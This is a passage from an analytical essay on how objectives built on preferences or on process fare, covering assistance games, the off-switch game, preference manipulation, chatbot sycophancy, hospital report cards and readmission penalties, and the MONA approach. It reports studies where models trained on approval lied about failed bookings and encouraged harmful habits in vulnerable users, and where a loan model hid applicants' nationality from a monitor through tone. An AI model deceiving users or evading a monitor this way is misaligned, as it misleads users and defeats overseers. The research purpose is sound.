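Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual theory of choice, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × utility). A high β means the person nearly always picks what is best for her, and β = 0 means she picks at random. Suppose a resident chooses tea over coffee 73 percent of the time. Tea must be worth one point more to her than coffee if β = 1, and two points more if β = 0.5. If β = −1, she tends to choose against her own wishes, and coffee is worth one point more.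 All three explanations fit her behaviour equally well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that even favouring simpler explanations can't rule out the absurd third one. A system that serves informed preferences therefore depends on its designers' assumptions about human error, and a bad assumption could justify ignoring what the resident says.

### Machines that are uncertain what people want

A designer can build a machine that represents its uncertainty about a person's preferences, rather than settling those preferences in advance. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) sets out the standard version of what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world, and both are rewarded according to the person's reward function. The person knows that function, while the robot starts with only a probability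 for each function she might have. If she wants coffee, the robot is rewarded when she gets it, but doesn't acquire a taste for coffee itself.

In the paper's example, the person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Ninety paperclips are then worth 46.8 to her, and the mixed batch is worth 50. On her own turn, two paperclips would be worth 1.04 and one of each would be worth 1, but making two paperclips might suggest to the robot that she cares mainly about paperclips. By making one of each, she gives up 0.04 and shows the robot that she wants the mixed batch, which is worth 3.2 more. This gives her a reason to teach the robot what she wants and the robot a reason to learn it.

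The same idea gives a machine a reason to ask before acting. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person stop it. Suppose a care robot thinks a drug has a 70 percent chance of being worth 10 to a resident and a 30 percent chance of being worth −20. Giving it without asking has a positive expected value, 7 − 6 = 1. But if the robot asks and the resident knows what is good for her, she accepts the drug only if it would help, which raises the expected value to 7.

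This reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident or trusts her answers less. The last column shows how often she could answer wrongly before the robot would do better by not asking.

| Robot's confidence that the drug helps | Value of acting | Value of asking, if she is always right | Highest error rate at which asking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
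| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine is sometimes wrong to defer to people, since a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are imperfectly rational, a machine will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a machine so uncertain that it always waits for approval may be too inefficient to be useful.

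These results are only partly reassuring for a care home. A machine that treats the answers of people with dementia as unreliable has less incentive to respect their refusals, and people with dementia were among those whom American nursing homes drugged.

Until recently, researchers had tested assistance games only on very small problems. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the builder had in mind. A simulated builder completed 71 percent of the house in 200 actions when working alone, and 80 percent in 158 of its own actions with the assistant's help. In one session with a person, the assistant built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others. Human players rated the assistant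 nearly as helpful as an expert human.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's score depends on the person's real goal and not on her feedback. That is true in Minecraft, where the researchers can compare the result with a plan of the house, but nobody has a similar plan of what a user wants from her life. The plan of the house also stays the same throughout the game, and the original definition of an assistance game assumes that the person's reward function never changes.

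### Changing tastes instead of satisfying them

If an objective judges only whether people's preferences are satisfied, an optimiser can meet it either by giving people what they want or by changing their preferences to ones it can easily satisfy. People's preferences change over time, and a system that talks to them every day can help to change them.

Suppose Mina values an evening of music at 8 and an evening of drama at 3. If a streaming service shows her drama for three evenings, she will value drama at 10 from then on, and music still at 8. The service is planning her next 30 evenings and has to decide whether to judge them by her current tastes or by the tastes she would acquire.

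| Tastes used to judge the evenings | Music throughout | Drama throughout | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her initial tastes | 240 | 90 | Music |
| Her tastes on each evening | 240 | 279 | Drama |
| Her final tastes | 240 | 300 | Drama |

The final-tastes objective most favours changing her, because it values even the three evenings she disliked at 10 each. With continuously updated tastes, those evenings count against the change, so the result depends on how far ahead the service plans. Music scores higher over ten evenings, by 80 to 79, but drama scores higher over eleven, by 89 to 88.

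Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). If a change in preferences raises the average reward available, a system that uses continuously updated preferences will cause that change once it plans far enough ahead. They think recommendation systems that maximise engagement over time resemble this case. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is closer to the final-tastes objective, because people judge an answer after it has had a chance to influence them.

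Judging by initial tastes protects Mina, but it can trap someone whose initial tastes were bad. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who would rather not see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he came to believe them. If the system first measures Bob's preferences after he becomes a believer, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he later recovers it will try to convert him back. Judging by initial preferences can even favour changing a person. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that judged by his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

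Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either. It would protect Mina's taste for music, but it would make clickbait attractive, because the user clicks today and loses trust in the service only later.

Carroll and colleagues therefore consider rules that block unwanted influence directly. One requires people's preferences to develop as they would have without the system. Another allows a policy only if every version of the person the system could produce would consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing. If Mina would have listened to music anyway, both rules leave her listening to music.

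But the same numbers could describe a child who values cartoons at 8 and books at 3, and a teacher who could make books worth 10 to the child. The rules that stop the streaming service would also stop the teacher, because the child who loves cartoons would object to the lessons. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious to allow much help. They note that changing the details of an example can make the same influence look good or bad. The numbers don't show whether Mina knew what the service was doing and could have stopped it, or whether learning to read gives a person more opportunities than learning to like drama. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that an objective of satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish respecting people's agency from shaping what they want.

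### Chatbots trained on approval

Companies can count how often users press a chatbot's thumbs-up button, but they can't observe what users want from it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training a chatbot to win approval. They trained small language models on feedback from simulated users in conversations about therapy, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics.

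In the booking conversations, the software failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to lie and say it had made the booking. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lies stopped, but the model began to discourage people from travelling at all, asking, for example, whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The lie makes the user's feedback an unreliable measure, while the weather remark is an attempt to change what the user wants.

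The therapy conversations included users who approved when the model encouraged habits such as drug use. Even when only 2 percent of users responded this way, the model learned to recognise them from clues in their descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Tests for flattery and toxic language often detected no change. The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues deliberately made some of them gullible, so real people might respond differently. But the experiment shows that an average approval score can hide serious harm to a small group.

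OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with real users. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a GPT-4o update, fully released by 25 April 2025, made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users without good reason.

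Before the release, a small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response, then began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. This is good evidence that approval can mislead a company, though OpenAI had changed several things at once and can't say how much of the effect came from the ratings.

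OpenAI promised in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when flattery pleases people at first but later disappoints them. It would not help if flattery gradually changed what satisfied them, as drama did for Mina.

Sycophancy went well beyond one update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 online forum posts in which the forum's members had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

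Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel with either a sycophantic or a more critical chatbot. On seven-point scales, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves as more in the right by about one point and less willing to repair the relationship by about half a point. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9 percent higher. The chatbots heard only one side of each quarrel, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. But a system trained on these ratings would learn to flatter all of them.

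*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks to study longer-term effects. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that affirmed their views, and others with a neutral one. The table compares these two groups.

| Outcome after repeated use | Sycophantic compared with neutral |
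|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions (out of 7) | 5.51 compared with 5.70 |
| How much better people understood participants than the chatbot did, in their view | 0.13 points compared with 0.56 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference |

The loss of social satisfaction is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had planned the measure as exploratory. Participants didn't see less of their friends, but those friends seemed to compare less well with a chatbot that always responded with understanding. This may be a case of changing the person, since participants' standard for judging other people seems to have shifted.

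In a separate experiment, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one instead of a neutral or challenging one. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. But they chose after short conversations and without knowing the three-week results, so we don't know what they would have chosen if they had known them. This weakens the argument, open to someone who wants to satisfy preferences, that adults are entitled to easy company.

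### Preferences that adapt to bad circumstances

People's preferences can become a poor guide to their welfare even without manipulation. The philosopher Jon Elster used Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, to illustrate an adaptive preference, one shaped by what a person has come to regard as possible. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum raise the same problem about people living in poverty or under oppression, who may stop wanting what they have never been able to have. If a care home saves money by cancelling every outing, residents may eventually stop asking for them. If welfare is measured by counting unmet requests, it would then appear to improve.

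Defenders of preferences can appeal to what residents would want if they knew about other possibilities. This works for someone who has never heard that other homes arrange outings, but less well for someone who knows about them and has sincerely lost interest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a preference that has adapted to oppression or addiction needn't rest on any mistake of fact or reasoning, so more information may not change it.

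A better reply is that adaptation is often healthy. Someone who can no longer walk may come to love chess, and it would be insulting to tell her that her contentment doesn't count. Many patients in health states that the public rates as worse than death value their own lives. The care home seems objectionable because it could have provided the outings and it gained from residents' resignation. That explanation is plausible, but it depends on how the preference arose and what alternatives people had, which a satisfaction score doesn't record.

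Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should treat people's preferences as evidence about what it ought to do, not as its target. People usually have reasons for their preferences, and a system that knows only which option someone prefers can't tell whether those reasons are good. Some values are also hard to compare, so a woman choosing between a career abroad and caring for her father may have no settled ranking for anyone to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have an assistant follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated. On their account, a good assistant helps the woman understand her choice without pretending to know the answer, avoids manipulating her, and refuses to harm other people on her behalf.

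Someone who favours preferences can object that the standards also have to come from people's judgements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this, and say that much existing training already works that way, because companies ask raters whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally enjoyed it. The distinction between standards and preferences is still useful, since OpenAI's published standards for its models discouraged sycophancy while its users' ratings appear to have encouraged it. But a rater who applies a good standard can still be fooled, like the users who couldn't see that their booking had failed.

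### A chatbot mode for long-term wellbeing

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, still focus on outcomes but replace immediate approval with long-term wellbeing. They argue that every provider should offer at least one mode that users can choose and that is optimised for their long-term wellbeing. They give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a person who hasn't replied is still interested in her. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but if she hears it for weeks she may put off facing the truth, and rating any single answer won't reveal this.

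They suggest asking volunteers days or weeks later about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals, and using established questionnaires on life satisfaction. The training signal that is easiest to obtain would reward features of a single answer that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as encouraging someone to see another person's point of view. The hardest to obtain would compare whole conversations by how they turned out. Users could choose a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them.

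Critics can call this paternalistic, because someone has to decide what counts as wellbeing and the system then steers people towards it. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement and be free to overrule it. They concede that default settings and labels could still steer people. Their reply meets much of the objection, since it isn't paternalistic for a coach to be strict with someone who hired them for that.

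A harder case remains, which Carroll and colleagues describe. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If she can always overrule the assistant, it may fail her when she most needs it. If she can't, her earlier instruction binds her even though she may have changed her mind for good reasons. Anderson and colleagues favor following her later request. Doing so limits the damage from a bad definition of wellbeing but also reduces the benefit of a good one.

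Measuring later doesn't remove the incentive to change people either. A coach scored on low regret could help its users make better decisions or persuade them that their bad decisions were fine. Anderson and colleagues want training to set explicit limits on manipulation, so their objective would also need some rules about method.

### How preferences perform on the three routes

How easily someone can corrupt the measure depends on what evidence of preference the objective uses. Thumbs-up ratings are easy to corrupt, as the false bookings showed. An assistance game resists this kind of corruption in theory, because lying to a person doesn't satisfy her real preference for a ticket. But a working system still has to infer her preferences from signals it can influence.

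The most serious weakness of objectives built on people's preferences is that they can be met by changing what people want. Such an objective gives a good reason not to sedate a woman who wants to stay awake, but a weaker reason not to turn her gradually into someone who would rather sleep. Always judging outcomes by her initial preferences blocks some of these changes but also blocks growth.

An objective based on people's preferences handles the question of who is counted better than one that only reduces suffering. Most people want to go on living, so Smart's ruler would frustrate billions of preferences by killing them. But this protects only people whose preferences the objective includes. A company that surveys its current users gets a better score when dissatisfied users leave. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the sycophantic chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person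 in the quarrel, who didn't rate the chatbot and may have been owed an apology.

Including everyone raises the question of how much weight each person should get. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain assumptions about rationality, a social objective that respects unanimous preferences must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and he argued for equal weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a chatbot that writes stories copied from copyrighted work, which most users would say they would enjoy. If a thousand readers each gain 1 unit of utility and the original writer loses 500, equal weights favour copying. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto instead. This would protect the writer however many readers there are, because it limits what the system may do to her.

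## Objectives that judge the process

Objectives that judge the process take three main forms: hard limits, step scores and fair procedures. A copyright holder's veto is a hard limit, since it restricts what a chatbot may do to a writer however much the chatbot's readers would gain. In a care home, a hard limit might forbid staff to drug a resident who hasn't agreed. A step score might give staff a point each time they explain a treatment or answer a call light quickly. Under a fair procedure, residents might vote on how to spend the activities budget, and the home would accept whatever they chose.

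Staff can make up for a low step score on one task with high scores on others, but they cannot make up for breaching a hard limit by answering more call lights. A fair procedure sets no target to maximise, although people can still rig the vote.

### Side constraints and the history of an outcome

Nozick gave the best-known defence of hard limits in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He called them side constraints, because they restrict how people may pursue their goals without being goals themselves. A nurse bound by one may not secretly drug a resident, even to prevent two similar druggings. Nozick's reason is that each person has a separate life. If staff sedate a resident to give her neighbours a quiet night, she loses and they gain, and no one person experiences both the loss and the gain. A designer can rewrite such a limit as a ranking of outcomes, but only by tying the ranking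 to one agent and one moment.

Nozick applied similar reasoning to wealth. An end-state principle judges a distribution by who has what, while a historical principle judges it by how they came to have it. In his example, a million people each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. Nozick asks how the result could be unjust if the money was fairly theirs and they paid willingly. An objective that scored only equality would rate the result as worse, and meeting it would require banning such payments or repeatedly taking the money back.

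Historical principles can also permit terrible results. Sen pointed out that a large famine can happen without anyone violating anyone else's property rights, because people who lose their wages may be unable to buy food that is still on sale. Nozick left open whether people may break a side constraint to avert a moral catastrophe. Anyone who thinks they may has to decide how bad the outcome must be, and so must measure outcomes too.

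### Using happiness research without maximising happiness

Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, argues for fair procedures and against a proposal that governments assess each new regulation by adding up its effects on everyone's happiness. Besides the risk that officials and citizens would distort the figures, Stutzer objects that the proposal turns citizens into "metric stations", who report how they feel but don't help to decide anything.

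People care about how a decision is made as well as what is decided, and economists call the benefit they get from the process procedural utility. Stutzer cites an experiment by Benjamin Olken in 49 Indonesian villages. In some randomly selected villages, everyone voted directly on development projects, while in the other villages representatives chose them. The two methods produced similar projects, but villagers who had voted directly were much more satisfied with the choice and more likely to think it fair.

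Supporters of maximising happiness can reply that surveys would measure this satisfaction, so a government that maximised happiness would hold votes. But the government would have a reason to hold votes only while they pleased people, and it could replace them with a convincing pretence of consultation.

Stutzer also doubts that the estimates are good enough to maximise. Two studies of the same British reform, which made children stay at school for an extra year from 1972, reached opposite conclusions about its effect on life satisfaction. Policies can also have side effects. Reducing the stigma of unemployment might make unemployed people happier but also weaken their efforts to find work, and so make generous benefits harder to afford.

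Stutzer would use happiness research to diagnose problems and compare institutions, then leave decisions to democratic debate. People could then challenge a mistaken estimate before it affected policy. But a fair vote can have an unfair result. If mobile residents outnumber bedridden ones, they can vote to spend the whole activities budget on outings. Stutzer therefore wants people to agree on the basic rules while they are still uncertain how those rules will affect them. Residents who did so would probably include a hard limit on what a majority could take.

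### Surgeon report cards

Governments have judged hospitals both by what happens to patients and by what staff do, which allows a direct comparison between the two kinds of objective. In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for patients' health, so that surgeons who accepted difficult cases wouldn't look worse than they were.

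The adjustment can only use information in the records. Suppose it gives two patients the same 5 percent risk of death, but a surgeon can see that the true risks are 2 percent and 8 percent. A surgeon who turns away patients like the frailer one will have 40 percent of the deaths the adjustment predicts, without becoming any more skilful.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested whether this happened by comparing trends in the two states with trends elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. The researchers needed heart patients whom hospitals couldn't select, so they studied elderly people who had had a heart attack, since almost all who survive the first moments go straight to hospital.

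After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were 3.7 to 5.3 percent less ill than expected from trends elsewhere, as measured by their hospital days and spending in the previous year. Heart attack patients did not become healthier. Their chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13 percent, but the whole increase was among the healthier patients.

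Patients who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack did worse. Their readmissions with heart failure rose by a little over two percentage points, on a base of 9.4 percent, and repeat heart attacks by about half a point, on a base of 5.5 percent. Deaths in this group rose significantly in one version of the analysis but not in the other. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

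Earlier studies had credited New York's report cards with large reductions in deaths, but those studies covered only people who had surgery. That group becomes healthier when surgeons refuse sick patients, so its death rate can fall while more people die overall. The report cards' one clear benefit was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals.

Later reviews are more favourable. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) reports that systematic reviews find mostly positive effects and perhaps fewer deaths, but that the studies vary too much to be confident in these results. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) finds evidence of modest improvements, but also of surgeons avoiding high-risk cases. These findings answer the objection about selection only where the underlying studies also followed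 the patients surgeons turned away.

### Penalties for readmissions

In 2010 the United States announced the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, under which Medicare cuts payments to hospitals whose patients return unusually often within 30 days. Penalties began in October 2012 and at first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. A readmission can indicate poor care, but it can also be what the patient needs. A hospital can therefore lower its rate by treating patients better or by refusing to readmit them.

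Two large studies published in 2018 had conflicting results on whether deaths rose. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) compared four successive periods covering 8.3 million hospital stays. The table shows how much the death rate within 30 days of discharge changed from each period to the next, in percentage points.

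| Condition | Before the announcement | After the announcement | After penalties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Pneumonia | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |

The extra deaths were mainly among people who hadn't been readmitted, which fits the fear that hospitals were turning away patients who needed to be admitted. Heart attack patients showed no such increase. But when Wadhera and colleagues counted deaths within 45 days of admission instead, they found no significant effect of the penalties for any of the three conditions.

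The starting date matters because an earlier discharge can move a death from the hospital to the patient's home without shortening the patient's life. Figures in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* (Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2018) suggest this happened with pneumonia. Between 2006 and 2014, deaths in hospital fell from 5.3 to 4.0 percent and deaths in the month after discharge rose from 7.6 to 8.6 percent. The combined share of patients who died at either stage stayed near 13.2 percent. For heart failure the combined share rose from 12.7 to 13.6 percent, although patients were also sicker when they arrived.

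Khera and colleagues tested whether the monthly trend in deaths after discharge changed when the programme was announced or when penalties began. For heart failure, deaths were already rising, and they found no significant change in the trend at either date. But their estimate is compatible with the rise speeding up by as much as 0.015 percentage points a month after the announcement. Over the 30 months before penalties began, that would add 0.45 percentage points, so the result can't rule out an effect as large as the one Wadhera and colleagues reported.

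*Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* compares death rates with projections from earlier trends. The rate for heart failure was 0.67 percentage points above the projection for white patients and not significantly above it for black patients. The rates for pneumonia matched the projections for both groups. A small increase in heart failure deaths is plausible, but the evidence for an increase in pneumonia deaths is weak, and none of these studies proves that the penalties caused any deaths.

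Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, compared hospitals that faced different incentives under a penalty for readmissions and found that heart attack deaths fell. Better care explained about half of the fall in readmissions, and hospitals' choices about which returning patients to admit explained the rest. On this evidence, the penalty both improved care and encouraged selective admission.

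The penalties may not even have reduced readmissions. Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, argue that the methods used in most earlier research often can't isolate the programme's effect, and their own analysis finds little effect. One reason may be that hospitals can rarely change whether they pay. More than half paid a penalty in each of the first five years, which Ziedan and Kaestner attribute largely to differences between patients that the risk adjustment misses.

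Part of the apparent success came from how Medicare counts readmissions. A patient under "observation" may lie in the same ward, with the same doctors, as someone admitted for a short stay, but Medicare classes her as an outpatient and leaves her out of the readmission rate. In *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022) recalculated the rates with these patients included. The table gives the fall in readmission rates in percentage points.

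| Method | Penalised conditions | Other conditions | Extra fall for penalised conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official definition | 1.48 | 1.13 | 0.35 |
| Counting observation stays | 0.66 | 0.76 | −0.10 (not significant) |

Hospitals may not have done this to avoid penalties, since other Medicare rules also encouraged observation stays. *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* finds that, once penalties began, observation stays grew only slightly faster for the penalised conditions than for others. Whatever the motive, the change in who was counted made the programme look more effective than it was. *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the official readmission rate still left out observation stays.

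### Scoring hospitals by what staff do

A process measure records whether staff gave the recommended care, such as aspirin after a heart attack. It gives staff a target they control, and it removes the surgeons' main incentive to select healthier patients, because a doctor can give aspirin to a dying patient as easily as to a healthy one and get full credit.

The disadvantage is that following the recommended steps may have little to do with survival. In *Hospital Quality for Acute Myocardial Infarction* (2006), Bradley and colleagues found that the standard measures of heart attack care together explained only 6 percent of the variation in 30-day death rates between US hospitals. *Variation in clinical outcomes and process of care measures*, a review of research on pneumonia, found consistent differences in the care hospitals gave, but little evidence linking those differences to patients'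 outcomes.

A weak link doesn't show that the treatments are useless. If nearly every hospital gives aspirin, aspirin can't explain why some have more deaths than others. Death rates may also be a poor measure of care. The systematic review *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?* calls the link between adjusted death rates and quality of care "largely unreliable". The weak link is therefore a problem for judging hospitals by deaths as well as for judging them by steps.

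Process measures can also reward box-ticking. American hospitals once had to give pneumonia patients antibiotics within four hours of arrival, which pressed doctors to treat before they were sure of the diagnosis. *Misdiagnosis of Community-Acquired Pneumonia and Inappropriate Utilization of Antibiotics* (Kanwar et al., 2007) compared patients at one hospital before and after the rule. More patients received antibiotics in time, but the share of patients admitted for pneumonia who had it fell from about 76 to 59 percent. The hospital met the rule more often partly by giving antibiotics to people who didn't need them.

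Combining measures hasn't clearly solved the problem. *Combined impact of Medicare's hospital pay for performance programs* examines three schemes that together reward or penalise hospitals for quality and safety. Only one of 13 death rates fell significantly after the schemes began, and that result did not hold up in further checks. The rewards and penalties tied directly to death rates were modest, so the study provides little evidence about what stronger incentives would do.

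### Rewarding steps of reasoning

Uesato and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison using language models that solve maths problems, in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*. An outcome-based objective rewards a correct final answer, while process supervision rewards each sound step. The two methods produced similar numbers of correct answers, but models trained only on answers more often reached them through faulty reasoning, unless a learned judge stood in for the feedback on steps.

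In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder problems. They generated many attempts at each problem and used a trained checker to pick one. A checker trained on individual steps picked a correct solution for 78 percent of problems, compared with 72 percent for a checker trained on final answers.

Many developers then returned to rewarding final answers that a program could check. DeepSeek, which trained its R1 model this way in 2025, reported that reasoning steps were hard to define and hard to check, and that the model could easily exploit a learned judge. Rewarding final answers suits mathematics, where a correct answer is hard to fake, but few welfare outcomes are as easy to verify.

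### Approval before the outcome

A different approach rewards a step for how useful it looks in advance. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues propose training an agent to maximise its reward for the current action alone. An ordinary agent learns to maximise

reward now + expected future rewards

whereas a MONA agent learns to maximise

reward now + an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be

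The overseer makes this forecast without seeing the action's results, so an agent gains nothing from a harmless-looking action that sets up a high score later, unless the overseer has its own reasons to approve of the action.

In one experiment, a language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises any mention of it. The model then accepts or rejects the application after reading only the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time.

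Under ordinary training, the reward for a correct decision also shaped how the model rewrote applications, so it learned to convey the applicant's nationality through its tone. For a Welsh teacher who earned slightly more than she spent, it wrote that her debts were low compared with her income. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that she had very little money to spare. The monitor almost never flagged this. The model appeared to follow the required process, but its decisions still depended on nationality, which the process was meant to exclude.

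Under MONA, the reward for the decision did not affect how the model learned to rewrite applications, so training did not reward hiding clues about nationality in them. Changing the applicant's nationality made almost no difference to the model's decisions. It scored about as well as any system could without using nationality, but lower than the ordinary model.

In this experiment the lost performance is welcome, because it came from discrimination. But MONA would also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Experts first took the move for a blunder and later called it brilliant. A MONA agent would probably not learn to play it, because no overseer would have approved it. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against training current systems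 with MONA, because they thought the risks did not yet justify the loss in performance.

The approval must not depend on results. In another version of the loan experiment, the forecast came from having a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scoring the copy's decision. The agent learned to use tone to influence the copy, and the discrimination returned.

MONA also doesn't prevent bad actions that win immediate approval. Farquhar and colleagues accept that it can't prevent sycophancy, because a chatbot that flatters its user is rewarded immediately. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about how useful an action will be. In a care home, an overseer who believes quiet residents are contented would approve of sedating them, and a MONA agent would learn to do it.

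### Checklists for medical advice

When no program can check an answer, developers increasingly score it against a checklist, or rubric. A rubric for medical advice covers how the adviser behaves, not whether the patient recovers. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes training a health assistant with criteria that a panel of doctors strongly agreed on, such as referring emergencies for urgent care and responding suitably when the facts are uncertain. Using only these criteria should make the reward more consistent, but it leaves out questions that good doctors disagree on.

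*Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that choosing criteria to suit each question worked better than using one fixed list or letting a model write a new list every time. The advantage also appeared on a test from a different source. But checklists supplied both the rewards and the main scores, so the gains are weaker evidence that patients would get better advice.

Training on rubrics can make answers more complete but less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same patterns in a weaker form when they scored their trained medical models again on HealthBench, a separate set of medical rubrics. Nearly a quarter of HealthBench's criteria concern things an answer should leave out, a larger share than in the training rubrics. This suggests that more balanced rubrics may reduce the loss of accuracy, though they would not rule it out.

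HealthBench subtracts points for harmful content, but an answer can earn them back elsewhere. For example, a hypothetical rubric might offer 20 points for useful content and deduct 5 for a dangerous dose. A thorough answer that includes the dangerous dose might then score 18 − 5 = 13, beating a safe but shorter answer that scores 12. A hard limit would reject the dangerous answer regardless of its other content, so a rubric for medical advice needs some criteria that points earned elsewhere can't offset.

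### When to add an outcome check

Judging the process works best against bad methods that someone has already identified and can observe. A rule that staff must obtain consent prevents them from openly sedating a resident who refuses, and a measure of treatment given doesn't reward a surgeon for avoiding frail patients. But all three routes remain open in some form. Staff can record conversations about consent that never took place, wear down a resident until she agrees, or leave people out of the consent figures by classifying them as unable to decide.

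Even honest staff who follow every rule can do harm if the rules are wrong. If a recommended drug turns out to be dangerous, the hospital with perfect adherence will give it to the most people. Scoring the steps alone can't reveal this harm, so someone also has to check what happens to the patients.

The hospital studies suggest that an outcome check is more reliable when the people it judges can't choose who is counted. Dranove and colleagues could see the harm from report cards because they followed all heart attack patients, including those who never had surgery. Sabbatini and colleagues got a truer picture of readmissions by counting everyone who returned to a hospital bed.

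The effect of checking outcomes also depends on how the results are used. If a care home's income depends on how calm its residents are, its staff again have an incentive to sedate them, which the consent rule was meant to remove. Independent inspectors can use the same information to judge whether the rule is working without giving any home much to gain from sedation. The loan experiment supports keeping these uses separate, since the discrimination came back as soon as approval depended on results. However, this separation slows improvement, because a home that finds a better way to care for people must persuade someone to change the rules before it gets any credit.

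Inspectors can also check whether a step achieved its immediate purpose. Suppose two homes both have signed consent forms for every resident on medication. An inspector asks 20 of these residents in each home what their drugs are for, and 17 can explain in the first home but only 4 in the second. Unless the residents differ greatly in how well they can understand and remember, the forms in the second home probably don't record real consent. This check takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to measure the residents' happiness, but it can't help residents whose dementia prevents them from answering.

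## Objectives built on capabilities

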